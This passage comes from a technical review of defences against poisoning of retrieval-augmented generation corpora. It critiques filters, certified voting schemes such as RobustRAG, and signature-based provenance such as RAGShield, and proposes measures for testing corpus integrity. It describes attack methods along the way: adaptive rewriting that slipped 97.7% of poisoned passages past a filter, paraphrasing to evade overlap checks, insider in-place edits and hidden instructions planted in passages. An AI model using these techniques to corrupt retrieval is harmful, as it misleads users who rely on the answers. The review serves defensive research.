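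Errors in re-implementing a filter can badly distort its measured performance. In an earlier draft, the paper's re-implementation of another filter, DRS, mistakenly blocked 98.5% of the clean passages on Natural Questions because of a re-implementation error. Correcting the error reduced the figure to 15.4%.

Kumar and Sahaym also propose a way to predict which tests will overstate how well filters work. Their "profile" of a set of poisoned passages consists of the share that contain the target question and the share whose length is normal for the corpus. They say it works for whole corpora, but they had only four to check. For single combinations of corpus, attack and filter, it predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases, little better than guessing, so it isn't reliable enough for an operator to use when choosing a filter. The survey of the 21 evaluations and the result for RAGuard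 don't depend on it.

Removing only one clue can also mislead. Deleting the question raised the miss rate of their own filter by 42 percentage points on the financial corpus but by only one point on the medical corpus. Matching the length of the clean texts raised it by 98 points on the medical corpus and by one point on the financial corpus.

In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness in their own three-layer defence. One layer discards passages whose opening words largely repeat the question. Against the standard attack on Natural Questions, two layers held the success rate to 3%. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it, the overlap layer discarded almost nothing and the success rate rose to 32%. Turning on the third layer, in which a language model checks each passage against its own knowledge, cut the rate to 15% but added 16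 to 19 seconds per question.

An attacker who can test passages against the filter can do even better. Kumar and Sahaym built an attack that repeatedly rewrote each passage, checking after each change whether their own filter would admit it. With at most 500 checks per passage, 97.7% of the poisoned passages got through.

### When almost nothing is poisoned

About half of the passages in the Natural Questions experiment were poisoned. In ordinary use, nearly all passages will be clean, so a larger share of the filter's warnings will be false alarms.

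Suppose 10 of 10,000 retrieved passages are poisoned. The filter catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500 passages. It therefore raises about 508 flags, of which 8 are right:

share of flags that are right = 8 / (8 + 500) ≈ 1.6%

If half of the 10,000 passages were poisoned, the same filter would catch 4,000 and wrongly flag 250, so 94% of its flags would be right. The filter is no better in this case, but more of the passages it checks are poisoned.

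For half of the flags to be right in the realistic case, the filter could wrongly flag only about 8 clean passages, or 0.08% of them. The perplexity filter in the table came closest, at 0.5%, but it caught nothing. Measuring a rate as low as 0.08% takes thousands of clean passages. Kumar and Sahaym had at most 200 for setting several of the thresholds, and one mistake in 200 is already 0.5%.

Newer filters have the same problem. *GuardRAG* (October 2026) reports removing all the poisoned passages in one set of attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Across its tests, it removed at most 10% of the clean passages, which the paper presents as a low rate. A filter that caught all 10 poisoned passages in the example and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones would raise 1,009 flags, 999 of them wrong.

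How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged passage. If a person has to review each one, they will soon lose patience with 508 flags for every 8 poisoned passages. If the filter discards them automatically, a system that retrieves ten passages per question loses half a passage on average. Users would hardly notice the loss where several documents contain the same fact.

The loss is more serious when only one document has the answer. RAGuard's perplexity scores depend on the passage, not the question, so a safety manual with unusual wording would fail the test every time it was retrieved. With a 5% false-positive rate, 5% of a company's files might never reach the assistant.

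### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, May 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately and the system combines the answers. RobustRAG doesn't try to recognise poisoned passages. A poisoned passage can still corrupt the answer drawn from it, but it can't influence how the model reads the others.

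The combination is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where each passage has one vote. Suppose a search returns ten genuine passages, of which eight lead to "Vizcarra" and two outdated ones lead to his predecessor. Each passage an attacker inserts pushes the lowest-ranked genuine one out of the top ten. In the worst case, every displaced passage supported the right answer and every inserted one votes for the runner-up.

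| Passages inserted | Genuine votes left, right to wrong | Votes after the attack | Is the right answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 2 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 to 2 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 to 2 | 5 to 5 | No |

In general, the result is safe if the lead among the remaining genuine votes is larger than the number of inserted passages. This holds however the passages are worded and whatever the attacker knows about the system, so it is a much stronger assurance than a low miss rate against a particular attack.

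Written answers are harder to count, since "Vizcarra" and "the president is Martín Vizcarra" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. With ten usable answers, it keeps only keywords that appear in at least two, then has the model write a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages. A single poisoned passage can't get a new word onto the list, because that word would appear only once, but it can raise the count to two for a word that one genuine answer already contained.

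Xiang and colleagues therefore check the answer the model writes from every set of keywords an attacker could produce. They count a question as certified only if all the answers are correct. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that pass, and no attack within the stated limit can push accuracy below it.

The 2024 figures are for ten retrieved passages, one of them corrupted, and two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. It was 31% to 38% on the version with short written answers and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. Each test had 100 questions, so these percentages could be off by nine or ten points.

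Without an attack, the system correctly answered 78% to 81% of the multiple-choice questions, so the guarantee covered most of its right answers. On short-answer questions it was right 61% to 71% of the time, and the guarantee covered only about half of its right answers. Real attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the short-answer version with poisoned passages and hidden instructions, accuracy was still 56% to 72%.

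Certified accuracy describes performance on a test set. Computing it requires the correct answer and the genuine passages for each question. An operator has neither for a live question, so a user can't find out whether their answer falls within the guaranteed share.

Reading passages separately should also help against InceptionRAG, the attack that splits a false conclusion between two harmless-looking passages, because the model never processes the two together. For the same reason, the model can't easily combine genuine facts from different documents. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that require this to future work.

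### How thin coverage breaks the guarantee

If only one of the ten passages mentions the president of Peru and the others are irrelevant, the right answer leads by one vote to none. A single inserted passage makes the vote 1 to 1, so the guarantee fails. With two relevant passages, the guarantee holds against one inserted passage only if it displaces an irrelevant one.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can protect an answer unless useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. They retrieved their passages through Google Search, which usually finds several pages on a news topic. The standard research corpora have fewer relevant passages per question. RAG Security Bench found that for most questions in the original Natural Questions corpus, the retriever returns only one passage that supports the right answer. Cheng and colleagues, who counted relevant texts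 more loosely, found no more than five for most questions.

A company that deliberately keeps only one authoritative file on each subject has the same problem. It could store several copies of each file, but any error in the original would be copied too and would also get several votes.

The guarantee also fails when many passages are poisoned. Certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupt. Zhou and colleagues compared RobustRAG with TrustRAG under actual attacks. With five passages per question from Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against RobustRAG 27% of the time when one passage was poisoned, 46% with two, 63% with three and 83% with all five.

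### Later methods with guarantees

Shen and colleagues, whose team includes three of RobustRAG's creators, designed ReliabilityRAG partly to keep the information that RobustRAG loses when it reduces answers to keywords. The difference is clearest in long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies and another model graded them out of 100, ReliabilityRAG averaged 80.1 without an attack and 77.9 with a hidden instruction in the top-ranked passage. RobustRAG averaged 61.2 without the attack and 60.4 with it.

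ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is less solid. If at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt, the chance that any of them survives the filter shrinks towards zero as the number of passages grows. This holds only if the model that checks for contradictions makes few mistakes, and the allowed error rate falls as passages are added. With eight genuine passages out of ten, the rate at which it wrongly reports a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below 6.25%. With 16 out of 20, the limit is about 3%.

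Shen and colleagues' checking model is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests also count other kinds of mistake, so its error rate on contradictions alone could be lower, but the figures don't establish that it meets the theorem's conditions. The good results with ten passages are therefore experimental, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them. If the checking model never made a mistake, the method would be safe as long as fewer than half of the passages were corrupt.

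*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small groups from the retrieved passages and combines their embeddings. Its standard test uses eight passages, one of them poisoned, and groups of three. If the draws are random, 62.5% of the possible groups contain no poison. If two of the eight passages are poisoned, that share falls to 36%, so this method too has far fewer clean groups to use.

All of these methods count passages, so an influence operation that publishes ten pages gets ten votes, while a government office that publishes a single correct page gets one. To give each publisher one vote, the system would need reliable provenance, which it can't work out from the text alone.

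## RAGShield: signing documents before they enter the corpus

RAGShield, proposed in 2026, has publishers establish each document's provenance by signing it before it enters the corpus. The idea comes from software updates. A computer checks the developer's digital signature before installing an update and refuses the update if the signature is missing or wrong, whether or not the code looks malicious. In the same way, RAGShield can reject a false document that a text filter would let through.

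A different 2026 paper, also called RAGShield, checks numerical claims against other documents and is the one included in the earlier count of research. Here, RAGShield means the signing system unless stated otherwise.

A publisher digitally signs a document with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed. *VectorSmuggle* describes how software developers extended this method to whole supply chains. The sigstore project attaches signatures to published programs, and in-toto adds a signed statement for each step that produced them.

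### The attestation and the check

In RAGShield, each document comes with an attestation, a short record with six entries. Suppose Alice, the sales manager in the ConfusedPilot study, publishes her genuine sales report.

| Entry | Example for Alice's report | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the report's text | Reveals any later change |
| Source | Regional sales department | Names the issuer |
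| Trust tier | Official | Sets the report's weight in the ranking |
| Key | The department's public key | Shows which key to check against |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:15 | Helps distinguish old versions from new ones |
| Signature | Made with the department's private key | Binds the other entries together |

At ingestion, the system recomputes the hash from the text and checks the signature against a key the operator trusts. If Eve, the employee who planted a false report, copies Alice's attestation onto her own file, the hash won't match. If she writes a new attestation in the sales department's name, she can't sign it without the department's private key.

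The operator also needs its own list of which keys may claim which tier. Otherwise Eve could use her own valid key to sign a report and label it "official".

A forged attestation is a clear reason to reject a document. A missing attestation is harder to deal with, because many legitimate documents don't have one. An operator can refuse unsigned documents or admit them with a low trust score so they rank lower.

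### How trust changes the ranking

RAGShield multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by the trust in its source:

score = similarity × trust^α

The exponent α sets how much trust affects the ranking. At α = 0, every trust factor equals 1, and the system ranks by similarity alone, like an ordinary retriever. At α = 1, an unsigned passage with a similarity of 0.95 and a trust of 0.1 scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. An official passage with a similarity of 0.70 and a trust of 0.8 scores 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56, so it ranks higher even though it matches the question less well. For these two passages, any α above about 0.15 puts the official one first.

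Better wording can't make up for the missing signature. PoisonedRAG gets its passages retrieved by copying the question into them, but even with the maximum similarity of 1, the unsigned passage would score only 0.1. This is an advantage over the text filters, which an attacker can often get around by rewriting the passage.

A true document that nobody signed gets the same penalty. The technician's unsigned note corrects a wrong valve pressure in the official manual, but if the note and the manual have the similarities in the example, the manual's wrong figure scores nearly six times as high as the correction.

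The correction can rank below documents on other subjects. At a trust of 0.8, an official passage needs a similarity of only about 0.12 to beat the note's score of 0.095. If the system applies the formula to the whole corpus, an unrelated document such as the staff parking policy might rank above the note. The problem is smaller if the retriever first shortlists passages by similarity and applies trust only to those, but any official passage on the shortlist would probably still beat the note.

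Lowering α to 0.5 raises the official passage's threshold to about 0.34, which helps the note and the attacker equally. An operator could instead reserve one of five places for the best unsigned passage and label it as unsigned. That would keep the note visible but also leave room for a poisoned passage, and in the PoisonedRAG experiment one was often enough for the attack to succeed. The passages in that experiment were not labelled by source, so the label might reduce the damage.

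### What the test found

The RAGShield experiment used a corpus of 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 queries.

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 8–13% |
| Signatures alone, against insiders with valid keys | 8–11% |
| Full system | 0% |
| Insiders who edit an existing document in place | 17.5% |

Signatures alone did almost nothing against insiders, because an insider's signature is genuine. The full system also checks whether a new document contradicts other sources, so it can catch a false document that carries a valid signature.

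The other RAGShield paper, on numerical claims, found the same weakness. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, attacks by an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often against a signature check as they did with no defence. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* therefore assumes that a document with valid provenance can still be malicious, and its system doesn't fully admit new documents on provenance alone.

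The full system's 0% attack success rate doesn't include in-place edits, which succeeded more often than the other attacks did with no defence. This is probably because an edit removes the correct text as it adds the false text, leaving less for a contradiction check to compare. Rechecking the hash whenever the system retrieves a passage would expose an unsigned edit, but an insider with a valid key can sign the new version. A company could require a second person's signature on changes to important files, though this would slow corrections.

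The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the attack succeeded on only 8% of the 200 questions without a defence. The defence therefore prevented 16 false answers, and zero successes in 200 is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. PoisonedRAG succeeded far more often against undefended systems. The rate here may be low partly because there were only 63 planted documents. If each was written for one question, at least 137 questions had no planted document of their own.

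The corpus was also tiny and had about one attack document for every eight passages. A larger corpus would contain more legitimate disagreement, such as old and new versions of the same rule, so a contradiction check could raise more false alarms.

The experiment simulated its signatures, so it didn't test the parts of a signing system that tend to fail in practice, such as issuing keys, storing them safely and withdrawing them after a theft. It also simulated the rival defences, so its comparison with them is weak evidence.

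### Does the claimed bound hold?

RAGShield comes with a mathematical claim about the most an attacker can achieve:

success rate with RAGShield ≤ (unsigned documents / all documents) × success rate without it

If the operator refuses every unsigned document, the unsigned share is zero, so the bound is 0%. This is correct for an attacker who has no valid key and no other way into the corpus. But if the operator admits new unsigned documents, the bound can fail badly.

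If all 2,681,468 original texts in the PoisonedRAG corpus were signed, for example, and an attacker added five unsigned ones, the unsigned share would be about 0.00019%. Multiplying that share by the experiment's 97% success rate gives a bound of about 0.00018%, or one success in roughly 550,000 attempts. But the experiment reached 97% with just five passages per question.

The ranking rule might keep the attacker's passages out of the top five, but α doesn't appear in the bound. At α = 0 the system ranks passages as it would without RAGShield, so the success rate must equal the baseline, but under the bound it would be hundreds of thousands of times lower.

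At α = 1, unsigned passages will usually rank below signed ones, and the success rate may be close to zero. At α = 0.15, an unsigned passage with a similarity of 0.95 scores about 0.67, while an official passage with a similarity of 0.60 scores about 0.58. An attacker who chooses a question that no official document answers well could then fill the top five. So a strict ranking can produce the promised result, but the unsigned share of the corpus doesn't explain it.

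Insiders break the bound in another way. If every document has a valid signature, including the malicious ones, the unsigned share is zero and the bound on attack success is 0%. In the experiment, insiders succeeded 8% to 11% of the time against signatures alone. The bound therefore has to exclude anyone with a valid key, including the attackers who did best in the test.

The rate could be read more charitably as an average over all the questions users ask. PoisonedRAG barely affected questions it didn't target, so a few unsigned documents may well affect only a small share of all questions. This isn't guaranteed, because one document can affect many questions, as the altered Reddit results did in the Cornell study. A low average also wouldn't help someone who asked the targeted question.

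A sounder bound would use the passages the model actually reads:

success through unsigned text ≤ P(at least one unsigned passage reaches the top k)

An operator would have to measure this probability on questions an attacker might choose, and the result would usually be much less reassuring than the share of the corpus that is unsigned.

### What other systems sign

A signature protects only the exact material it covers. RAG systems split documents into passages, embed the passages and sometimes summarize them, so a signature on the original file doesn't automatically protect what the model reads. Other designs put signatures or hashes at different points. They include D-RAG, Proof-Carrying Answers, the VectorPin protocol from *VectorSmuggle*, and a blockchain system that Liu, Che and Li (2026) describe in *TrustRAG*. This TrustRAG is unrelated to the text filter of the same name.

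| System | What it signs or hashes | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| D-RAG, February 2025 | Data that experts have approved, and its sources | The approved data haven't changed |
| Proof-Carrying Answers, 2025 | Each passage | The passage belongs to a registered snapshot and hasn't changed |
| RAGShield, 2026 | The document, its source and its trust tier | The holder of a recognised key issued this text |
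| VectorPin, May 2026 | Each embedding, the text behind it and the model that made it | Nobody has altered or swapped the embedding since |
| Blockchain TrustRAG, August 2026 | The document and its combined expert score | The score comes from valid votes on this document |

*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single corpus with several communities, each devoted to one subject. Experts in a community vote on new data before it enters the database. The system then records hashes of the data and their sources on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can rewrite. Cryptography hides who proposed a document and how each member voted, so the privacy in the paper's title refers to the people involved. The experiments test document ranking, voting speed and how well the system handles more members.

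Proof-Carrying Answers checks passages closer to the final answer. Liu, Che and Li describe a system in which every retrieved passage has a signature and a Merkle proof. To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes each passage, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which the publisher signs. The Merkle proof is a short list of hashes, about 20 for a million passages, that shows a passage was in the collection. The system releases a claim only if all the passages supporting it pass the check, and otherwise declines to answer.

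This method catches changes made after the publisher committed to the collection, but not falsehoods that were already there. In a talk that Mindstone published as *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the speaker acknowledges this limitation and hopes the method will stop about 58% to 60% of attacks, but presents no experiment to support that figure.

VectorPin was designed for a different threat, in which an employee smuggles confidential data out of a company by hiding it in slightly altered embeddings. When *VectorSmuggle* rotated embeddings by small angles, keeping the distances between them the same, statistical detectors did no better than chance. Any such change breaks VectorPin's signature. The same check would catch an attacker who altered a stored embedding to make a document rank higher. It wouldn't catch a false document that someone had embedded and signed in the normal way, or an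 attacker who had stolen the signing key.

Descriptions that a system generates from documents can escape all of these checks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested what happened when a hash list excluded a genuine new amendment to the building rules. The system correctly withheld the amendment's passages, but it had already used the amendment to write descriptions for its graph. These descriptions brought the new wording into the prompt in 14 of 16 measurable cases. This leak was useful because users still got the current rule. But poisoned text got through the same way, so descriptions need to inherit the trust status of their source documents.

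### Trust from experts or past behaviour

In RAGShield, a document's trust depends on its source. The blockchain-based TrustRAG instead asks a committee of experts to score each document. Cryptography keeps the individual scores secret to protect the experts from bribes and threats, while still proving that each vote came from a registered expert and that nobody voted twice. If five experts give scores of 8, 9, 7, 10 and 6 out of 10, the document's credibility is

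40 / (5 × 10) = 0.8

The system then adds credibility to similarity instead of multiplying:

score = α × similarity + β × credibility

Adding the weighted scores penalizes a relevant document with little trust less than RAGShield's rule does. With both weights at 0.5, a passage with a similarity of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.1 scores 0.525. It ranks below a passage at 0.70 and 0.8, which scores 0.75, but above an irrelevant official passage at 0.15 and 0.8, which scores 0.475. Under RAGShield's rule with α = 1, the irrelevant passage would rank above the relevant one with little trust. Adding also helps attackers more, because a close match to the question can make up for some missing trust.

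Expert review takes much more time than the cryptography. If a hypothetical company adds 200 documents a day and five experts each spend ten minutes on every document, review takes about 167 hours of work a day. On a laptop, proving that a vote was valid took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds with the faster method, and finalising the scores from 100 votes took just over a second. Liu, Che and Li measured only this kind of performance and didn't test whether the system stops poisoning.

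Trust can also come from past behaviour. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) gives each source a score that rises or falls with the usefulness of its material and feedback from users, so a new source can earn trust without an official title. But an attacker could supply good documents for months and then use the resulting reputation to promote a false one.

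*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to score credibility and describes this as verifying a document's provenance. The score is an estimate and doesn't prove who issued the document, but it may be useful when documents are unsigned.

### Was RAGShield the first?

RAGShield's claim to be the first framework of its kind is hard to defend unless that kind is defined narrowly. D-RAG was already checking documents before admission in February 2025, and a poster, *Blockchain Based Privacy Preserving Framework for Distributed RAG*, had presented the idea in July 2024. Liu, Che and Li describe DeRAG, a 2024 system in which a network of validators checks data from several sources.

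Signing the evidence wasn't new either. Besides Proof-Carrying Answers, *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) had specified a system that cryptographically anchors the sources an answer cites and gives auditors a verifiable receipt. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) had suggested using source trust scores both when building the index and when ranking passages. It had also proposed that the model express uncertainty when equally trusted sources disagree, which RAGShield's ranking formula can't do.

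VectorPin and the blockchain-based TrustRAG came later, so they don't affect the claim. RAGShield may still have been the first to combine attestations modelled on software supply chains with this ranking rule and a check for contradictions. The combination is useful, but being the first to use it is a much smaller claim than being the first to verify provenance in RAG.

### Signed falsehoods and unsigned truths

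Rhodes and Kang (2026), who propose signed packages of professional work in *Beyond the Document*, write that "A signature records what was issued; it does not make every statement true." If Alice makes an arithmetic mistake in her sales report, the signature proves only that the mistake is hers. Expert approval has the same limit. Liu, Che and Li warn that a high score in their system reflects endorsement by the committee, not factual accuracy.

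The Pravda network could sign all of its articles, and every signature would be valid. The signatures could still help a RAG operator, who could block the network's key or count 150 websites that share a key as one publisher. But the network could easily create a new key for each site. A RAG operator can prevent that only by deciding in advance which publishers to recognise, and this brings back the disagreement over which sources to trust.

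Signatures are more useful for limiting the damage after a source turns out to be bad. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz record a signed provenance entry for every passage at ingestion and index the entries by source. If a company learns that someone has stolen a supplier's password, it can find everything the supplier's account contributed and remove it, without waiting for users to report wrong answers one at a time. This may also remove some good documents, but the company can restore them after checking them.

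This approach assumes that publishers sign their documents, but on the open web they rarely do. HTTPS confirms which site sent a page, but it doesn't attach a signature that a RAG operator could check after a crawler has saved the text. A Reddit comment has an account name, but that is weak evidence of who wrote it. The best-known scheme for signing media, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is mainly for images, video and audio.

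RAGShield's ranking gives no protection when a search returns only unsigned pages, because multiplying every score by the same 0.1 leaves the order unchanged and the best-matching poisoned page stays at the top. If a few pages are signed, the ranking will favour their publishers, whether or not they know the most about the subject. First-hand accounts from ordinary people, which are often the reason to search a forum, would be among the first to disappear from the results.

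### What the large vendors offer

Companies that rent their RAG systems from a large vendor can't simply switch on a signature check for the corpus. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, mostly as it stood on 22 May 2026. All four can retrieve documents and link answers to sources, but none offers cryptographic provenance for the retrieval corpus.

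The citations these services return are useful, but they don't prove where a document came from, because the model generates them and nothing makes later tampering evident. Ansari assessed retrieval logs and citations against 12 combinations of attacker role and ability. Their protection was adequate in none, partial in four and inadequate in two, and the other six didn't apply.

*VectorSmuggle* surveyed seven widely used products and found the same gap in the underlying databases. Both surveys cover standard features as of mid-2026, so vendors may have added the missing ones since, and customers can build their own.

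A lack of cryptographic skill probably doesn't explain this. Ansari notes that Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Signing a corpus is harder to organise. A vendor can sign its model's output with its own key, but a customer's documents come from many departments and suppliers, each of which would need a key and a reason to use it.

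A company can check signatures itself before uploading files, which would keep out unsigned documents from outsiders. After the upload, it has to trust the vendor to search those files and no others. Liu, Che and Li describe one possible remedy, VeriRAG, which lets a vendor prove that its search results came from the agreed corpus. For a 37-gigabyte collection, producing a proof took 96 seconds and checking it took 3, which is fast enough for an audit but too slow for someone waiting for an answer.

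## What a test of corpus integrity and provenance would have to measure

A company that wants to compare signatures, filters and tracing tools has no standard test to run. Most published experiments begin with false documents already in the corpus and count the wrong answers that follow. A test of corpus integrity has to begin earlier, when someone tries to add or change a document, and continue after the operator deletes that document.

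The test also has to treat a company's own document store and the open web separately, because somebody decides what may go into the company's store, while nobody authorises web pages. Testers who work on a copy of the store also know which documents they planted, but nobody knows how many pages in a web search result are already deceptive.

### Measures for a company's own store

| Measure | How to calculate it | Failure it reveals |
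|---|---|---|
| Verifiable origin | Documents whose origin record passes a check ÷ all documents | Nobody can say where much of the corpus came from |
| Unauthorised additions admitted | Planted documents that enter the index ÷ planted documents submitted | The check at ingestion lets false documents through |
| Unauthorised edits detected | Edits that trigger an alarm ÷ edits made, with the hours each alarm took | Documents change after passing the check at ingestion |
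| Legitimate updates rejected | Genuine updates refused ÷ genuine updates submitted | The controls keep out corrections and new rules |
| Answers affected per corrupted document | (Wrong answers with the corruption − wrong answers without it) ÷ corrupted documents | A few documents do widespread damage |
| Time to trace and remove | Hours from the first wrong answer until the document leaves the index | The company notices or acts too late |
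| Effect remaining after removal | (Errors after removal − errors before the attack) ÷ (errors during the attack − errors before it) | Copies of the false claim survive elsewhere |

A single percentage for verifiable origin can mislead, because some evidence of origin is much stronger than the rest. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) defines four levels of evidence for operators who can't yet sign everything. From weakest to strongest, they are confirmation only of which website a document came from (maximum trust score 0.5), a hash taken at ingestion (0.6), agreement with several official sources (0.8) and a full signed attestation (1.0). The hash is an odd fit, since it shows that a document hasn't changed since it arrived but not who wrote it. A test should report the share of documents at each level.

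The test should also calculate the same shares for the passages the system retrieves in ordinary use. A company may have signed nearly all its contracts and manuals, but its employees may mostly ask about things covered only in unsigned notes.

To measure unauthorised additions, testers should try every route open to a real attacker, such as a shared folder, a supplier's feed and an employee's stolen account, and report the results for each route separately. A document that gets in with a low trust score still counts as admitted, because it can reach the model when nothing better matches the question.

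For edits, the delay before detection matters as much as the detection rate. If a program rechecks every document's hash every T hours and edits happen at random times, the average delay is T/2 and the longest is T. An attacker who knows the schedule can edit a file just after a check and keep the false text in place for almost T hours, so the longest delay is the better figure to report. Patil puts the time to compute one hash at about a millisecond. At that rate, a company could recheck 100,000 documents in under two minutes and has little reason to wait a day between checks.

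A hash detects small edits that a comparison of the old and new text's meaning can miss. In Patil's test of in-place edits, the insider changed one number in each document, for example from 1788 to 1789. The average similarity between the original and altered passages was 0.9964, where 1 means identical.

The sample of legitimate updates must include genuine corrections. RAGShield's contradiction check flags a new document if its embedding is similar to that of an authoritative document but not nearly identical. This description fits both a false version of a rule and a genuine version that the publisher has substantially rewritten. Testers who submit only clean documents on unrelated subjects would never see these false positives. They should also count documents held for human review, because a safety correction that waits three weeks in a queue is missing from the corpus for that time.

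An attacker may want the controls to reject good documents. Kumar and Sahaym list this as a goal, along with making the system distrust an honest source. For example, someone could plant a false price list before the real one arrives, so that the real one appears to contradict the existing record.

Published attacks differ widely in how many answers they change per document. PoisonedRAG used 500 passages to change 97 answers, or about 0.2 per passage. Patil's in-place edits to 20 documents succeeded on 35 of 200 questions, or 1.75 per document. In the Cornell study, altering one page per topic put a fictional product into about 54 of Co-STORM's 176 reports, or roughly five per page. These figures depend on how many questions the researchers asked about each topic (16 in the Cornell study). A company should therefore take its test questions from its own logs, in the proportions employees ask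 them, and count every additional wrong answer, including those the attacker didn't choose.

Time to trace and remove should run from the first wrong answer, because the wait for a complaint may be the longest part. Patil instead combines prevention and tracing in one formula for insider attacks:

defence = D + (1 − D) × F

A test needs separate figures for prevention and tracing. D is the share of attacks that the content checks catch, and F is the chance that the audit trail later identifies the source of an attack they missed. If D is 0.5 and F is 0.8, the combined score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, even though half of the attacks put a false document into the corpus.

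After the company removes the document and updates the index, testers should repeat the original questions and ask related ones. A remaining effect of 0 means the errors have returned to their earlier level, and 1 means removal achieved nothing. One likely cause of a figure above 0 is saved answers, as when Bob pasted Copilot's false sales figures into his own plan. Another is the summaries and graph descriptions that the system wrote from the document.

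### What changes on the open web

An operator that searches the web can still measure verifiable origin, but for most pages the best available evidence is the name of the site. A more useful figure is the number of independent publishers behind the passages in an answer. If six passages come from six sites in the Pravda network, the correct count is one. Automated tools will miss some connections between sites, so people would have to investigate a random sample.

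"Unauthorised additions admitted" has no direct equivalent, because anyone may publish. Testers can instead measure each step in the Cornell calculation: whether a false page or comment survives, whether the search engine shows it, whether the system retrieves it and whether the answer repeats it. They can test the last two steps on altered copies of search results without deceiving anyone.

Testers could measure indexing by publishing a harmless page on their own site, clearly labelled as a test and containing an invented term. They would record when a chatbot first cites the page, then delete the page and record when the chatbot stops citing it. This would give the delays for new and deleted pages, but it would not measure moderation on Reddit or Wikipedia.

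Hashes are not much use for detecting bad edits on the web, because news sites and forums constantly change their pages for legitimate reasons. An operator could save the text behind each answer, fetch the page again later and check whether the claim the answer used is still there. If Wikipedia editors have removed the claim, the answer should be reviewed. A change in a domain's ownership should also trigger a check, even if the new pages look like the old ones.

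A test would need to report the rate of wrongly rejected pages separately for each kind of publisher. A filter that removes only 2% of all honest pages could still remove most of the first-hand accounts of a rare illness. Operators would probably miss this loss if they tested only on well-known news sites.

An operator can also block a page only from its own results, and other sites may have copied it. In the GDI comparison, Claude agreed with false claims at about the same rate whether or not the researchers excluded the listed sites. The sample was small, but on those figures nearly all of the effect remained after removal. Measuring only how quickly an operator blocked the sites would have missed this.

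### Conditions for a fair test

RAGShield's experiment shows how an easy test can hide what each control contributes. With signatures switched off, its three content checks (for contradictions, missing corroboration and unusual claims) kept attack success at 0% in all five main attack categories. The full system also scored 0%, so the signatures made no measurable difference. The rate stayed at 0% when Patil varied α, the weight given to trust in the ranking, from 0 to 3. Signatures and trust rankings may help against harder attacks, but this experiment couldn't detect that.

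A harder test starts with an attacker who knows the defence. Xu and colleagues recommend giving the attacker everything except real secrets, such as private keys. They found that few published defences had faced such an attacker. Kumar and Sahaym also let the attacker know the thresholds and query the system to find out whether a planted document reached the model. A real insider could learn the same things by using the company's assistant.

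The attacker's budget is easiest to compare if testers count accepted edits. "Five documents" could mean five attempts or five successes, and the difference is large when a company has good controls. If ingestion checks admit one false document in 20, an attacker needs about 100 attempts to get five accepted. Testers should report both numbers. They should also report how many accounts were involved, because five documents from one stolen account are easier to find and remove together than five from separate accounts. Kumar and Sahaym similarly define the budget as documents per question spread over a number of identities.

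Some of those accounts should belong to insiders with valid keys. If the company requires a second person to approve important changes, the test should also include two insiders who work together and a rushed manager who approves every request.

Many defences assume that the existing corpus is clean. Patil tested what happens when it isn't by adding poison before turning on RAGShield's content checks, which compare new documents with old ones. No attacks succeeded when up to 2% of the existing corpus was corrupt. The success rate was 5.7% when 5% was corrupt and 12.9% when 10% was, and it rose no further up to 20%. Each level had only about 70 trials, so zero successes at 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.2% and doesn't establish that small amounts of old poison are harmless.

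Kumar and Sahaym likewise assume that the documents used to set a filter's thresholds contain no poison. A company installing a filter for the first time can't know that, so a fair test would poison some of those documents too.

The test should include questions that many good documents answer and questions that only one answers, with separate results for each, because RAG Security Bench found a large difference between them. Testers also shouldn't let the attacker see the exact questions. They can give the attacker a subject and a few examples, wait until the false documents are in place, and then draw the test questions from the logs.

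For subjects without a single right answer, Xu and colleagues propose measuring how much the answers shift overall across many questions. If 500 employees ask about a supplier's reliability, for instance, the measure could be the change in how favourable the answers are on average.

### A worked example with 100,000 documents

Suppose a company has 100,000 documents and receives 2,000 genuine updates a month. A program checks signatures at ingestion and rechecks every hash once a night. Another program looks for contradictions between new documents and old ones. Testers spend a month attacking a copy of the store. They get these results, all of them invented:

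| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Documents with verifiable origin | 82,000 of 100,000 (82%) |
| Retrieved passages with verifiable origin | 6,100 of 10,000 (61%) |
| False documents admitted from outsiders without a key | 3 of 300 (1%) |
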